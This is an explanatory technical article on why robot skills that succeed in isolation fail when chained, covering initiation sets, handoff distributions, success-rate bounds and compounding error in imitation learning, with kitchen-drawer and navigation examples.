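# Distribution shift at handoffs between chained learned skills

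## What a learned skill is and what happens when one follows another

A learned skill is a control program that a robot has learned from data for one task, such as opening a drawer, together with rules for when it may start and when it stops. Robots do longer jobs by running several skills in a chain. Each later skill starts with the arm and the room as the previous skill left them. Developers usually train and test a skill from a much narrower range of starting conditions, so a skill that works nearly every time on its own may fail often in a chain. Machine-learning researchers call a mismatch between the conditions in training and the conditions in use a distribution shift. In a chain, it arises at the handoff, when one skill gives up control and the next takes over. Most of what researchers know about distribution shift at handoffs comes from simulated robot arms moving household objects.

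### States, policies and episodes

The *state* is a full description of the robot and scene at one moment. It includes the joint angles, the gripper position, where each object is, and how far each drawer is open. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A policy rarely gets the full state. For example, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) trains policies on a simulated benchmark of 130 household tasks, and these policies receive camera images, joint and gripper readings, and an instruction in words.

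An *episode* is one attempt at a task. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes episodes as repeated trials, each ending with a reset to a standard state or to a state drawn from a standard distribution. Counting successes also requires a test. Liu and colleagues define a task as a distribution of initial states and a goal predicate, which returns 1 in states where the goal holds and 0 elsewhere. For "open the drawer", the predicate depends only on the drawer, and the simulator ends the episode once the predicate returns 1.

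Developers mostly obtain policies in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward. In behaviour cloning, a person performs the task several times, often by steering the robot remotely, and supervised learning fits the policy to the recorded state-action pairs. The usual reasons for preferring cloning in robotics are that nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring (*LeRobot*, 2026). The drawback is that fitting compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's only in states that occur in the demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore lists covariate shift, a change in a policy's inputs between training and use, among the primary obstacles to relying on cloned policies.

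### A skill as an option

Sutton and colleagues also supplied the standard formal definition of a skill, under the name *option*. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option is available.
- π is the option's policy.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Suppose the agent is in a state in I and picks the option. The policy π selects an action, the world moves to a new state s, and the option stops with probability β(s). If it does not stop, π selects another action, and this repeats until the option stops and the agent may pick another. The 1999 paper's example is an option called open-the-door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set restricts it to states in which there is a door.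 Sutton and colleagues also allow the decision to stop to depend on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state, so a designer can set a time limit.

A skill's termination condition is different from its *postcondition*, the test of whether the skill has completed its own subtask. For example, a skill can reach its time limit and stop with the drawer still shut. The two are easy to confuse in LIBERO because the goal predicate serves as both whenever the skill succeeds.

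The definition already contains a safeguard for chains. In the scheme Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, running option a and then option b means running a until it stops, then running b only if a stopped inside b's initiation set. This helps only if the initiation set is accurate, and the literature uses the term in two ways. In the 1999 paper, the designer declares the set. A docking routine might be available wherever the battery charger is within sight, whether or not docking works from all those places. Konidaris and Barto, in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, want the set to consist of the states from which running the option reaches its goal, and they estimate it with a classifier trained on the option's own successes and failures.

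Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, make this second sense exact. Write q(s) for the probability that the skill succeeds when it starts from state s, and choose a threshold p. The initiation set is then

I_p = { s : q(s) ≥ p }

(Bagaria and colleagues use a strict inequality, which makes no practical difference.) This is the sense that matters for chains, and an unqualified "initiation set" means I_p below. The set depends on the threshold, so a state from which a skill succeeds 95% of the time belongs to I_0.9 but not to I_0.99. It also depends on the policy. Bagaria and colleagues stress that once further training changes the policy, records of where the old policy succeeded and failed no longer describe the new one.

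Much research uses neither kind of set. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often assume an option can start in any state. Under that assumption, the rule about leaving out b never applies, and b runs from wherever a stopped.

### Why anyone chains skills

Training one policy for a whole job would avoid handoffs, but it is hard when the job is long. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021), which trains simulated robots to assemble furniture, points to the computation required and the burden of exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error has to search an enormous space of behaviour before it finishes a table. When a run of hundreds of small movements fails, the learner also has to work out which of them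 mattered. Klissarov and colleagues argue that this gets easier when the run is divided into segments that can be checked separately. Using separate skills also shortens planning, since a few decisions about which skill to run replace hundreds of decisions about how to move. Skills can also be reused, so a robot that can already open drawers need not learn to do so again for the next job.

Behaviour cloning avoids the exploration but requires demonstrations, and the number of possible jobs grows very fast with their length. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, point out that ten skills allow 5,040 ordered sequences of four without repeats (10 × 9 × 8 × 7). At the 50 demonstrations per task that Liu and colleagues provide, ten separate skills need 500 demonstrations, while separate training for every four-step sequence would need 252,000. The second figure overstates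 the need somewhat, because a policy trained on some orders may well handle others. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain why people want to train the ten skills separately and combine them afterwards.

Chaining skills also has drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues note that a fixed set of skills may leave out the best way to do a task. For example, a ready-made door-opening skill may fail on a stuck door that a push and a jiggle would have opened. Splitting a task in the wrong places can also slow learning. The main attraction of chaining is what they call modularity, the ability to reuse the solution to a subtask without considering exactly how it works. This is a substantial assumption for robots, because their skills act on the same physical objects and the changes one skill makes to them persist.

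### The drawer and the plate

Zhang and colleagues show how the assumption can fail with a two-step kitchen routine in which a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and then push a plate to the front of the stove. The setting is LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten LIBERO tasks that share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in the goal. The policy is π0.5, a vision-language-action model, meaning a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Zhang and colleagues keep its weights fixed, so it learns nothing during the routine. It performs both skills reliably when each starts from its usual scene, but it has learned to push the plate only with the drawer shut.

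1. The episode begins with the arm in its standard pose and the drawer shut. Either skill could start here, since this is the scene in which each of them was learned.
2. The drawer skill runs. The arm reaches the handle and pulls, the drawer slides out, and the goal predicate for an open drawer becomes true. In a test of this one skill the episode would now end as a success and the simulator would restore the scene.
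3. In the chain there is no restoration. Control passes to the plate skill with the arm still beside the cabinet and the drawer sticking out. Zhang and colleagues sort the differences from the plate skill's usual start into three groups: the *body* (the pose of the arm), the *view* (what the camera shows) and the *world* (where the objects physically are).
4. The standard remedy is re-homing, which returns the arm to its standard pose and leaves everything else alone. The body is now as it was in training. The open drawer remains, in the view and in the world.
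5. The plate skill runs. The arm sets off along the path that it follows when the drawer is shut, and that path crosses the space where the drawer now is. The arm hits the drawer, and the plate does not reach the stove. In the simulated trials this happened even after re-homing.

The drawer skill met its postcondition in full in step 2, and a more accurate or more dependable drawer skill would have produced the same collision. The plate skill had not got worse either. The unstated expectation that a finished drawer skill leaves the kitchen fit for pushing plates was wrong, because the drawer skill's postcondition covers the drawer and not whether the arm can reach the plate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between "done" and "not ready". The missing property can be called *readiness*, where a state is ready for a skill if it lies in that skill's initiation set.

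The drawer skill could end with the arm back in its standard pose, which would fix the mismatch in the arm's position but not in the drawer's. The job requires an open drawer, and the plate skill has only ever started with a closed one, so every success of the drawer skill ends outside the plate skill's training conditions.

The safeguard in the option definition would have prevented the collision only if the initiation set had excluded the state with the open drawer. If a designer had declared the plate skill available whenever a plate is on the table, the arm would have gone ahead. With a measured I_p, the skill would not have started, and the job would have been left unfinished but without a collision.

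### Three collections of starting states

Three collections of states are easy to confuse in an example like this one. The *training start distribution*, D, is the distribution of states from which developers trained and tested the skill. Developers choose D and can usually write it down. The initiation set is the set of states from which the skill would succeed often enough. It results from training and the physics of the scene, so it has to be measured. The *handoff distribution*, H, is the distribution of states that the skill meets in a particular chain, given that all the earlier skills succeeded. H is defined only once somebody has chosen the earlier skills and their order.

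For the plate skill, D is concentrated on a small group of arm and kitchen states, close to the one with the drawer shut and the arm in its standard pose. The initiation set has an irregular boundary and includes most of those states and some nearby ones. The states that H produces, and how widely they vary, depend on the rest of the chain. D and H are distributions and the initiation set is a set, so comparing their sizes means comparing the set with the states that D and H produce with any real frequency. The three have no fixed order of size.

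The initiation set can extend well beyond D. Zhang and colleagues found that the skill "turn on the stove", also learned with the drawer shut, still works with the middle drawer open because the arm's path to the knob is clear of the drawer. The open-drawer scene is therefore outside D but inside that skill's initiation set. So an unfamiliar starting state does not by itself mean failure, and the same open drawer can make one skill fail without affecting another.

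D can also include states outside the initiation set. A plate skill might occasionally miss when the plate starts at the far edge of its usual range, and those starting states are then in D but not in I_p for any strict p.

H may be narrower than D. If the previous skill always sets the plate down on the same spot, the plate skill starts from less varied states in the chain than in training, and if that spot suits it, it may perform better in the chain than in its own test. H may also be much wider than D. Lee and colleagues note that a robot assembling furniture can knock or throw other parts about while completing a step, so the states in which a skill has succeeded may include many kinds of disorder. Part of H then falls inside the next skill's initiation set and part outside, so the chain works on some runs and fails on others. With the drawer and the plate, H shares no states with D,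 and in the simulated trials the collisions also put H outside any useful initiation set.

H depends on the whole chain up to that point, not just on the previous skill. Suppose the robot opens the drawer, turns on the stove and then pushes the plate. The stove skill doesn't affect the drawer, so the drawer is still open when the plate skill starts. A test that ran only the stove and plate skills, starting with the drawer shut, would sample a different H.

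Roboticists had described when controllers can be chained reliably long before vision-language-action models. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) worked with a real robot that bats a ball with a flat paddle, steers it past an obstacle and brings it to rest. They treated each controller as a funnel whose mouth is the controller's domain of attraction (the states from which it draws the ball to its goal) and whose spout is the goal. They arranged the funnels so that each one's goal lay within the domain of the next. As long as their model of the ball and robot holds, this guarantees that a ball starting anywhere in the combined domains reaches the final goal. Lee and colleagues state the corresponding condition for learned skills, which is that the set of states in which one skill successfully ends must lie inside the initiation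 set of the next. Burridge and colleagues could meet their version because they had conservative estimates of every domain and could move a controller's goal by changing its settings. Someone who chains cloned policies generally has no such estimates, and the task itself may fix the goal, as it does with the drawer.

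## Why a skill's test result does not carry over to a chain

The plate skill was reliable from its usual scene, but in the chain it ran the arm into an open drawer. Any learned skill can fail this way, because a success rate measured over one distribution of starting states does not, on its own, limit what the success rate can be over another.

As before, q(s) is the probability that a skill succeeds when it starts from state s, D is its training start distribution and H is its handoff distribution. The argument has three premises:

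1. A test estimates the average of q over D. The tester draws starting states from D, runs the skill from each, and reports the fraction of successes. With enough runs, this fraction settles at the skill's *isolated success rate*.
2. The chain depends on the average of q over H, because H describes the states from which the skill starts there. This average is the *in-chain success rate*.
3. H can put its weight on states to which D gives little weight or none.

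A skill's success rate in isolation therefore gives, by itself, no useful lower bound on its success rate in the chain. Failing from every state in a region that is rarely sampled from D would barely lower the skill's test score, but the chain could start the skill in that region every time.

The first two premises are little more than definitions. The open drawer is an example of the third. *LodeStar* (2025), which presents a method for teaching robots long dexterous tasks from a few demonstrations, describes such handoff failures as a frequent result of naive chaining. Rejecting the conclusion requires a further fact that either ties H to D or rules out bad regions in q.

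### How success rates combine along a chain

Number the skills 1 to n, and give each its own q_i and H_i. For the first skill, H_1 is simply the distribution from which the whole job starts. The chain succeeds if every skill does, and the probability of that is a product of conditional probabilities: the first skill succeeds, then the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Given that skills 1 to i − 1 succeeded, skill i starts from a state drawn from H_i, by the definition of H. From that state s it succeeds with probability q_i(s), whatever happened earlier. Averaging over H_i gives the i-th factor, so

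P(chain succeeds) = E_H1[q_1] × E_H2[q_2] × … × E_Hn[q_n]

where E_Hi[q_i] is the average of q_i over H_i. This is exact. In particular, it doesn't assume that the skills succeed or fail independently, because any influence of earlier skills on later ones is already in the H_i.

In *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez prove a product of the same form for a plan made of options, with q in the formula above replaced by the probability that each option can start. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define the handoff distribution with the same conditioning, and their DiRL algorithm trains each skill on it. They give each skill a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its success probability, so they can add weights along a route instead of multiplying probabilities.

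The derivation needs s to be a complete description, including things that a tester can forget. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, found that after they loaded a saved simulator state, the arm's low-level controller could still hold an old target position. They had to reset that target to match the loaded pose, because otherwise a jolt in the first step could destabilise training. Similarly, if a policy stores recent camera images, s must include the images stored at the handoff.

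People often estimate a chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its skills tested in isolation, which amounts to replacing every H_i with D_i. The estimate is correct only if each skill has the same average success rate under H_i and D_i, or if the errors happen to cancel. The averages can match even when the distributions differ.

The shortcut does fairly well in an experiment by Nouri and colleagues. They trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it by 10 cm, as three separate skills. Of 450 runs of the chain, 430 got through reaching, 392 of those got through grasping, and 386 of those completed the lift. The in-chain success rates are therefore 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5%, and their product is the chain's overall rate of 85.8%. The isolated rates were 97.8%, 94.0% and 98.7%, which multiply to 90.7%, about five points too high. Roughly two fifths of that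 overestimate comes from reaching, which can't be affected by a handoff because it is the first skill. Chance could explain that part, as could ending training just after a run of good evaluations. A small gap is also expected here because Nouri and colleagues trained grasping and lifting from states that the preceding skill had left behind, which made D and H similar by design.

Without that precaution, the shortcut can go badly wrong. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated three-skill household chains with cloned policies trained only from each skill's usual starting states. In the ten chains they studied most closely, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average in isolation. If isolated rates multiplied, about 49% of runs would complete all three skills. In fact, 88.5% completed the first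 skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three. The second skill therefore succeeded in about 39% of the runs that reached it, and the third in about 22%. Wagh and colleagues selected these chains for their poor performance, so the gap is larger than in a typical chain.

Because a skill's in-chain rate depends on the skills before it, retraining one skill can change the rate of a later one. Suppose a predecessor succeeds in 80 runs out of 100 and its successor then succeeds in all 80. Further training raises the predecessor to 90, but in the ten additional successes it leaves the object in places where the successor fails. The chain still succeeds 80 times in 100, but the unchanged successor's in-chain rate has fallen from 100% to 89%.

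### A skill that scores 95% and then 0%

In a hypothetical room 10 metres by 10, one wall is a folding door. A robot has learned to drive to a charger on the far side of the room. The skill works from every starting point except those within half a metre of the door, where daylight washes out the camera image and the robot never sets off. That strip covers 5 of the room's 100 square metres, so the skill scores 95% when the developers test it from points chosen uniformly at random.

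A second skill brings the robot in from the yard. It starts at a random distance from the door and a random position along its width, drives straight in by steps of half a metre, and stops at the first step that ends inside the room. The handoffs are therefore all in the strip and spread evenly over it. The charging skill fails every time, so even if the entry skill never fails, the chain succeeds in 0% of runs instead of the 95% predicted from the isolated rates.

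The room is invented, but many skills also stop as soon as their postcondition becomes true, and the LIBERO simulator ends episodes the same way. The handoff states of such skills collect at the edge of the region that counts as success, while a test that samples its starts evenly from that region includes few at the edge. So one can't assume that handoff states are a random sample of the successful states.

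The navigation experiment of Nouri and colleagues has the same layout as the imagined room. Its GoTo skill walks to a target cell within one room of a four-room grid world. During training, GoTo started from uniformly random free cells, but in a chain it often starts from the cell just inside a doorway. A room in this 19-by-19 grid has about 64 cells, so a given entry cell received under 2% of the training starts. Training stopped once 95% of the last 200 episodes succeeded, and a policy could meet that criterion while failing every time from the entry cell. It is unclear whether GoTo had this weakness. Chains of GoTo and a door-crossing skill reached the goal in 55.5% of runs on new layouts, but the new layouts themselves could have caused some of the failures.

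### Two bounds on the difference

A tester who knows something about H as well as D can use two standard inequalities to bound the drop in the skill's performance. The room example shows that neither bound can be tightened without further information.

One uses the *total variation distance*, TV(H, D), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that H and D give to any one set of states. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no states in common. The two success rates differ by at most this distance:

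|E_H[q] − E_D[q]| ≤ TV(H, D)

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) contains a short proof that covers any bounded quantity. Applied to q, the proof starts from the difference between the averages, which is the integral of q × (H − D). Since H and D each total 1, subtracting ½ from q leaves this integral unchanged. The values of q − ½ lie between −½ and ½, so the integral can't exceed the total variation distance, which is half the integral of |H − D|.

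The other inequality uses M, the largest value of the density ratio H(s)/D(s), which measures how much more often a state turns up at handoffs than in tests. It limits failures:

1 − E_H[q] ≤ M × (1 − E_D[q])

This bound follows from writing the failure rate under H as an average over D in which each state is weighted by H(s)/D(s), then replacing every ratio with the largest one, M. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) uses a more general inequality that has this bound as a limiting case. The bound requires D to give some weight to every state that H can produce, because otherwise M is infinite.

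In the room, D gives the strip probability 0.05 and H gives it 1, so the distance is 0.95. Subtracting that from the isolated success rate of 95% leaves 0%, which is the true in-chain rate. The handoff density in the strip is 1/5 per square metre, compared with 1/100 in the test, so M is 20, and 20 times the 5% failure rate is 100%. Both bounds therefore equal the true rates. These figures depend on the handoffs being spread evenly over the strip; if the robot always stopped on a single line, the distance would be 1 and the ratio infinite.

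The two bounds are useful in different circumstances. The table applies them to a skill with an isolated success rate of 95%.

| Handoff states | Distance | Largest ratio | In-chain rate is at least (distance) | In-chain rate is at least (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in one half of the tested range, spread as in the test | 0.5 | 2 | 45% | 90% |
| Spread as in the test, except that 1% fall in a region that gets 0.01% of test starts | 0.01 | 100 | 94% | 0% |
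| Always in the strip by the door | 0.95 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Drawer open, when every test had it shut | 1 | infinite | 0% | 0% |

The distance bound gives no guarantee once the distance reaches the isolated success rate. The ratio bound gives none once M reaches 1 divided by the isolated failure rate, which is 20 for this skill. The ratio bound works well when the predecessor merely narrows the range of starts and badly when it occasionally does something strange, while the reverse is true of the distance bound. Neither bound gives a guarantee when the predecessor's normal result is something the successor has never encountered, as with the drawer.

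An empty bound doesn't mean the skill will fail. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the distance bound over-pessimistic for classifiers, because it allows for mistakes on any set of inputs, even one that no classifier of the kind in use could get wrong. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance only over sets that a chosen family of classifiers can pick out. One can estimate this narrower distance by training a classifier to tell samples of the two distributions apart. In their tests, classifiers predicting whether clothing reviews were positive made more errors when trained on data from more distant product types, such as books, than on data from closer ones, such as kitchen goods.

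The same method could compare handoff states with training starts, but it would not justify relying on isolated tests. A straight line separates the strip from the rest of the room, so even simple linear classifiers give the full distance of 0.95. A classifier can also always tell an open drawer from a shut one, so the distance would be the greatest possible both for the plate skill, which fails with the drawer open, and for the stove skill, which doesn't. A distance between distributions doesn't depend on the skill's q, so it can't separate the two cases. The bound of Blitzer and colleagues also includes a term for how well any single classifier could do on both kinds of data, which is unknown without labelled data from the new setting. For a robot, getting that data would mean running the skill from handoff states.

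### Matching a postcondition to a precondition

A chain can fail even when the first skill guarantees the condition that the second requires. In the room example, the entry skill's postcondition is that the robot is in the room. The charging skill declares the same condition as its precondition, and its developers tested it over exactly that range, yet the chain never succeeds.

The reply can be repaired with the condition that Lee and colleagues state, which is that the next skill's initiation set must contain every handoff state. *From Skills to Symbols*, by Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, proves that, once the first option can start, an agent is certain to be able to run the rest of a plan if and only if this condition holds at every step. For learned skills, the relevant set is I_p, the states from which a skill succeeds with probability at least p. If every handoff state lies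 in the successor's I_p, each factor of the chain rule from the second onwards is at least p. If the job's starting states also lie in the first skill's I_p, a chain of n skills succeeds with probability at least pⁿ, which is 97% for three skills at p = 0.99. A few handoff states outside the set lower this bound only slightly. If 2% of them fall outside I_0.99, the successor's success rate in the chain is still at least 0.98 × 0.99, or 97%.

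In the room, I_p leaves out the strip, so the repaired check would correctly reject the chain. But it calls for a measured initiation set and for knowledge of every state in which the predecessor might stop. An average over D supplies neither. (A tester who reports the worst case over a declared set of entry states, instead of an average, gets closer to what the check needs.)

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, describe the mismatch in simulated housework. A robot has to move to a can and then pick it up. If moving counts as complete once the can is visible, the robot may stop too far away for the gripper to reach it. Similarly, the robot can meet the postcondition for opening a door but end up with the next object out of view. Rui and colleagues handled the can problem by adding "within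 arm's reach" to the postcondition for moving. They also propose a more general solution, a separate readiness test that depends on which skill comes next. Reusable skills seem to need some test of this kind, because being close enough to pick up a can may have little to do with being ready to open a cupboard. No single postcondition for moving could cover every possible next skill without being needlessly strict for some.

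### More test episodes

A longer test would not necessarily expose a low in-chain rate, because more episodes only reduce the sampling error in the estimate of the average of q over D. If a skill succeeds in 98 of 100 test episodes, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 93.0% to 99.8%. With 9,800 successes in 10,000 episodes, the interval narrows to roughly 97.7% to 98.3%. Running a million episodes in the room would measure the charging skill's isolated rate of 95% very precisely, but the skill would still succeed in none of its chains.

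More test episodes help only when H stays within D and the tester can put a limit on the density ratio. Suppose a skill passes all of 100 tests. The upper end of the exact 95% interval for its failure rate is 3.6%, so if the density ratio is at most 20, the limit on its failure rate under H is 72%. If it passes all of 10,000 tests, the upper end is about 0.04%, and the same ratio gives a limit of 0.7%. A long, nearly flawless record is therefore useful if the tests cover the handoff states. If the skill actually fails 5% of the time, more tests only estimate that rate more precisely.

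A test's records can also contain more than its overall result. About 5 of 100 random starts in the room would land in the strip, and all of those would fail. A developer who marked the failures on a floor plan would probably notice the cluster. A developer who also knew where the entry skill stops could estimate the in-chain rate by weighting each test episode by H(s)/D(s), although the estimate would rest on about five episodes. Neither method works for the plate skill, because tests from its usual scene never include an open drawer.

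Rui and colleagues trained their skills on clean segments of human demonstrations. They hypothesise that more such data would not fully close the gap, because it would add examples where the skills are already competent. They did not test this, but it fits the argument, since a larger sample from D still contains no cases from outside D.

### Harmless and favourable shifts

A shift can be harmless, as the stove skill showed, or even helpful. If the entry skill drove on to the middle of the room before stopping, the charging skill's success rate in the chain would be 100%, five points higher than in its test.

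Chaining does not always lower success. The charging skill scores 95% on its isolated test whether the entry skill stops at the door or in the middle of the room, but its in-chain success rate is 0% in one case and 100% in the other. If the entry skill stopped at the door in some runs and in the middle in others, the rate could be anything in between. Because the isolated result is the same for all these chains, a developer can't use it to decide which ones to trust. Showing that a shift is harmless takes other evidence, such as runs started from real handoff states or knowledge of where the arm will pass.

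### Why success on every pair leaves triples open

Testing each skill after its predecessor would catch the failure in the room. But a longer chain can still fail even if every pair of skills in it works.

Suppose a robot can push a plate to the stove by a left-hand or a right-hand route, and takes whichever is free. Skill A puts a kettle on the left-hand route, skill B puts a pan on the right-hand route, and skill C pushes the plate. A followed by B works, since neither object is in the other's way. A followed by C works by the right-hand route, and B followed by C works by the left. In the chain A, B, C, both routes are blocked and C fails, even though every ordered pair in the chain, including A followed by C, has passed its test.

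The pair test of B and C left out the kettle. B doesn't touch it, so in the longer chain C starts with the kettle in whatever state earlier skills left it. Konidaris and colleagues give a condition that would prevent earlier skills from affecting C in this way. They call an option a *subgoal option* if the distribution of states it ends in doesn't depend on the distribution it started from. If every skill in a chain had this property, C's handoff distribution would depend only on B. One could then draw the skills as points, label the line between each pair with its success probability, and multiply along any path to get the success probability of that chain.

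Skills that move one household object among many rarely meet this condition. Konidaris and colleagues also describe a weaker kind, the *abstract subgoal option*, which brings some parts of the state to a fixed distribution and leaves the others unchanged. *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (2018) points out, for example, that moving an arm to a target position does not change where the robot's base stands. An effect of the first skill in a chain reaches the third through the parts of the state that the second leaves unchanged.

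*Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) notes that splitting an option according to where it starts can often restore the stronger property, so that within each group of starting states the results no longer depend on the exact start. Here, "put down the pan with the kettle on the left" and "put down the pan with the left side clear" would become two different skills. Pair tests would then be enough, but there would be more pairs to test, and someone would have to know that the kettle's position matters.

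Wagh and colleagues chose chains of three skills because three is the shortest length at which a skill can start from a state that an earlier handoff has already disturbed, since it includes two handoffs. Ten skills with no repeats give 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples to test.

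## How handoff failure relates to compounding error in imitation learning

Behaviour cloning has a well-developed theory of a related problem called compounding error. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, which takes the robot into a state slightly different from those in the demonstrations. The policy is less accurate there, so it makes another mistake and drifts further. Some handoff failures happen because this drift continues from one skill into the next. Others happen even if no skill makes a mistake, so a more accurate clone would not prevent them.

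### Why small mistakes can have a quadratic cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the clone chooses a different action in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits. The clone's expected total cost is then at most T²ε above the demonstrator's. The argument has four steps:

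1. Start the clone and the demonstrator in the same state. Until the clone first disagrees with the demonstrator, it visits the same states that the demonstrator would have visited.
2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the clone's error rate on the demonstrator's states at step t. Added up over all the steps, these rates come to Tε.
3. After the first disagreement the clone may be in a state that no demonstration contains, so nothing limits its error rate. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those.
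4. A chance of at most Tε, multiplied by a loss of at most T, gives T²ε.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is about T²ε/2. It reaches T²ε when all the mistakes happen at the first step and each one ruins the whole episode.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a clone that stayed on the demonstrator's states would make 0.1 mistakes per episode, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. For the same T and ε, the quoted formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes when the program predicts from its own previous output instead of the correct item.

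The bound is smaller for tasks that either succeed or fail. A run's total loss is then at most 1, so step 3 multiplies by 1 instead of T, and the clone's failure rate is at most Tε above the demonstrator's, or ten percentage points in the example above.

### Labels on the learner's own states

The loss in step 3 is so large because nobody has shown the clone what to do after a mistake. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that supplies the missing examples:

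1. The demonstrator performs the task, and supervised learning fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The learned policy runs and visits whatever states its own actions lead to. In early rounds the demonstrator may choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in irrelevant states.
3. The demonstrator labels each visited state with the action they would have taken there.
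4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy is fitted to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

Suppose the final policy has an error rate of ε on the states it visits itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that over a task of T steps, the policy's cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε. The proof compares two runs. In one, the learned policy acts for t steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. In the other, the demonstrator takes over one step earlier. The runs differ in a single choice of action, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy and the demonstrator disagree. Summing these differences as the takeover point moves from the start of the task to the end gives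 the bound.

If the demonstrator can recover from any single slip with an added loss of 5 (u = 5), the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 falls from 10 to 0.5, and it grows linearly with T as long as u stays the same. If a slip can't be undone, as when the robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the bound grows quadratically again. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant to this bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

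An older method by Ross and Bagnell, *forward training*, is even closer to the problem of chained skills. It trains a separate policy for every time step, in order, on the states that the earlier learned policies produce. Ross and colleagues call it impractical for long tasks because it needs so many policies, but with one policy per skill, a chain of ten skills would need only ten. DiRL, the reinforcement-learning algorithm of Jothimurugan and colleagues, follows the same pattern by training each skill on its handoff distribution.

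### Chains of perfect clones

In both compounding error and handoff failure, a policy encounters states produced by learned behaviour instead of states from its training data. Wagh and colleagues describe handoff failure as the covariate shift of behaviour cloning, appearing where skills are joined. However, handoff failure can occur even when each skill has an error rate of zero on its own training distribution, because one skill can succeed and still end in a state the next was not trained on. Compounding error does not arise in that case.

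Take a clone of a complete job and let ε be 0. The clone starts where the demonstrator started and takes the same action, so it arrives in the same next state, where it again takes the same action. It never leaves the demonstrated states, and the bound of T²ε is also 0. (The error has to be zero on every state that the demonstrator might visit, and not only on those in the recordings.)

Suppose developers train each skill in a chain separately, and each has zero error on demonstrations that began from its own training start distribution, D. The plate skill from the kitchen example copies the demonstrator perfectly whenever the drawer is shut. The drawer skill, also perfect, opens the drawer. The plate skill then starts outside D on every run, although neither skill has made an error. Ross and Bagnell's argument fails at its first step, which requires the clone and the demonstrator to start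 in the same state. Here the demonstrator started from D, which no run of the chain produced, and the clone starts from the handoff distribution, H.

Combining the success-or-failure bound with the distance bound from the previous section puts both problems into one formula. Suppose that the demonstrator of skill i always succeeds from D_i, that the skill lasts T_i steps, and that its error rate on the demonstrator's states is ε_i. Then

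in-chain failure rate of skill i ≤ T_i ε_i + TV(H_i, D_i)

where TV is the total variation distance. Adding this up over the skills limits the failure rate of the whole chain. More accurate cloning of skill i reduces its first term and leaves its second term as it was. With the open drawer the distance is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee even for a perfect clone. (The skill may succeed anyway, as the stove skill does.)

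Running DAgger on each skill separately would not fix this. Every round would start from D, so the demonstrator would never see the plate skill run with the drawer open and could not label the correct actions for that situation. The rounds would have to start from real handoff states or run the whole chain.

*BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark built on LIBERO, includes an example in which the first skill's intended result causes the shift. A robot puts a potato in a bowl and then moves the bowl to a cabinet, but it learned the second skill with an empty bowl. The more reliable the first skill becomes, the more often the bowl contains a potato when the second one starts. Taking the potato out would restore the familiar scene but undo the first skill's work. *BOSS* reserves the term "covariate shift" for small action errors that accumulate over time. It uses "observation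 space shift" for changes made by earlier skills that alter what the camera shows during the next skill but don't affect whether that skill is feasible.

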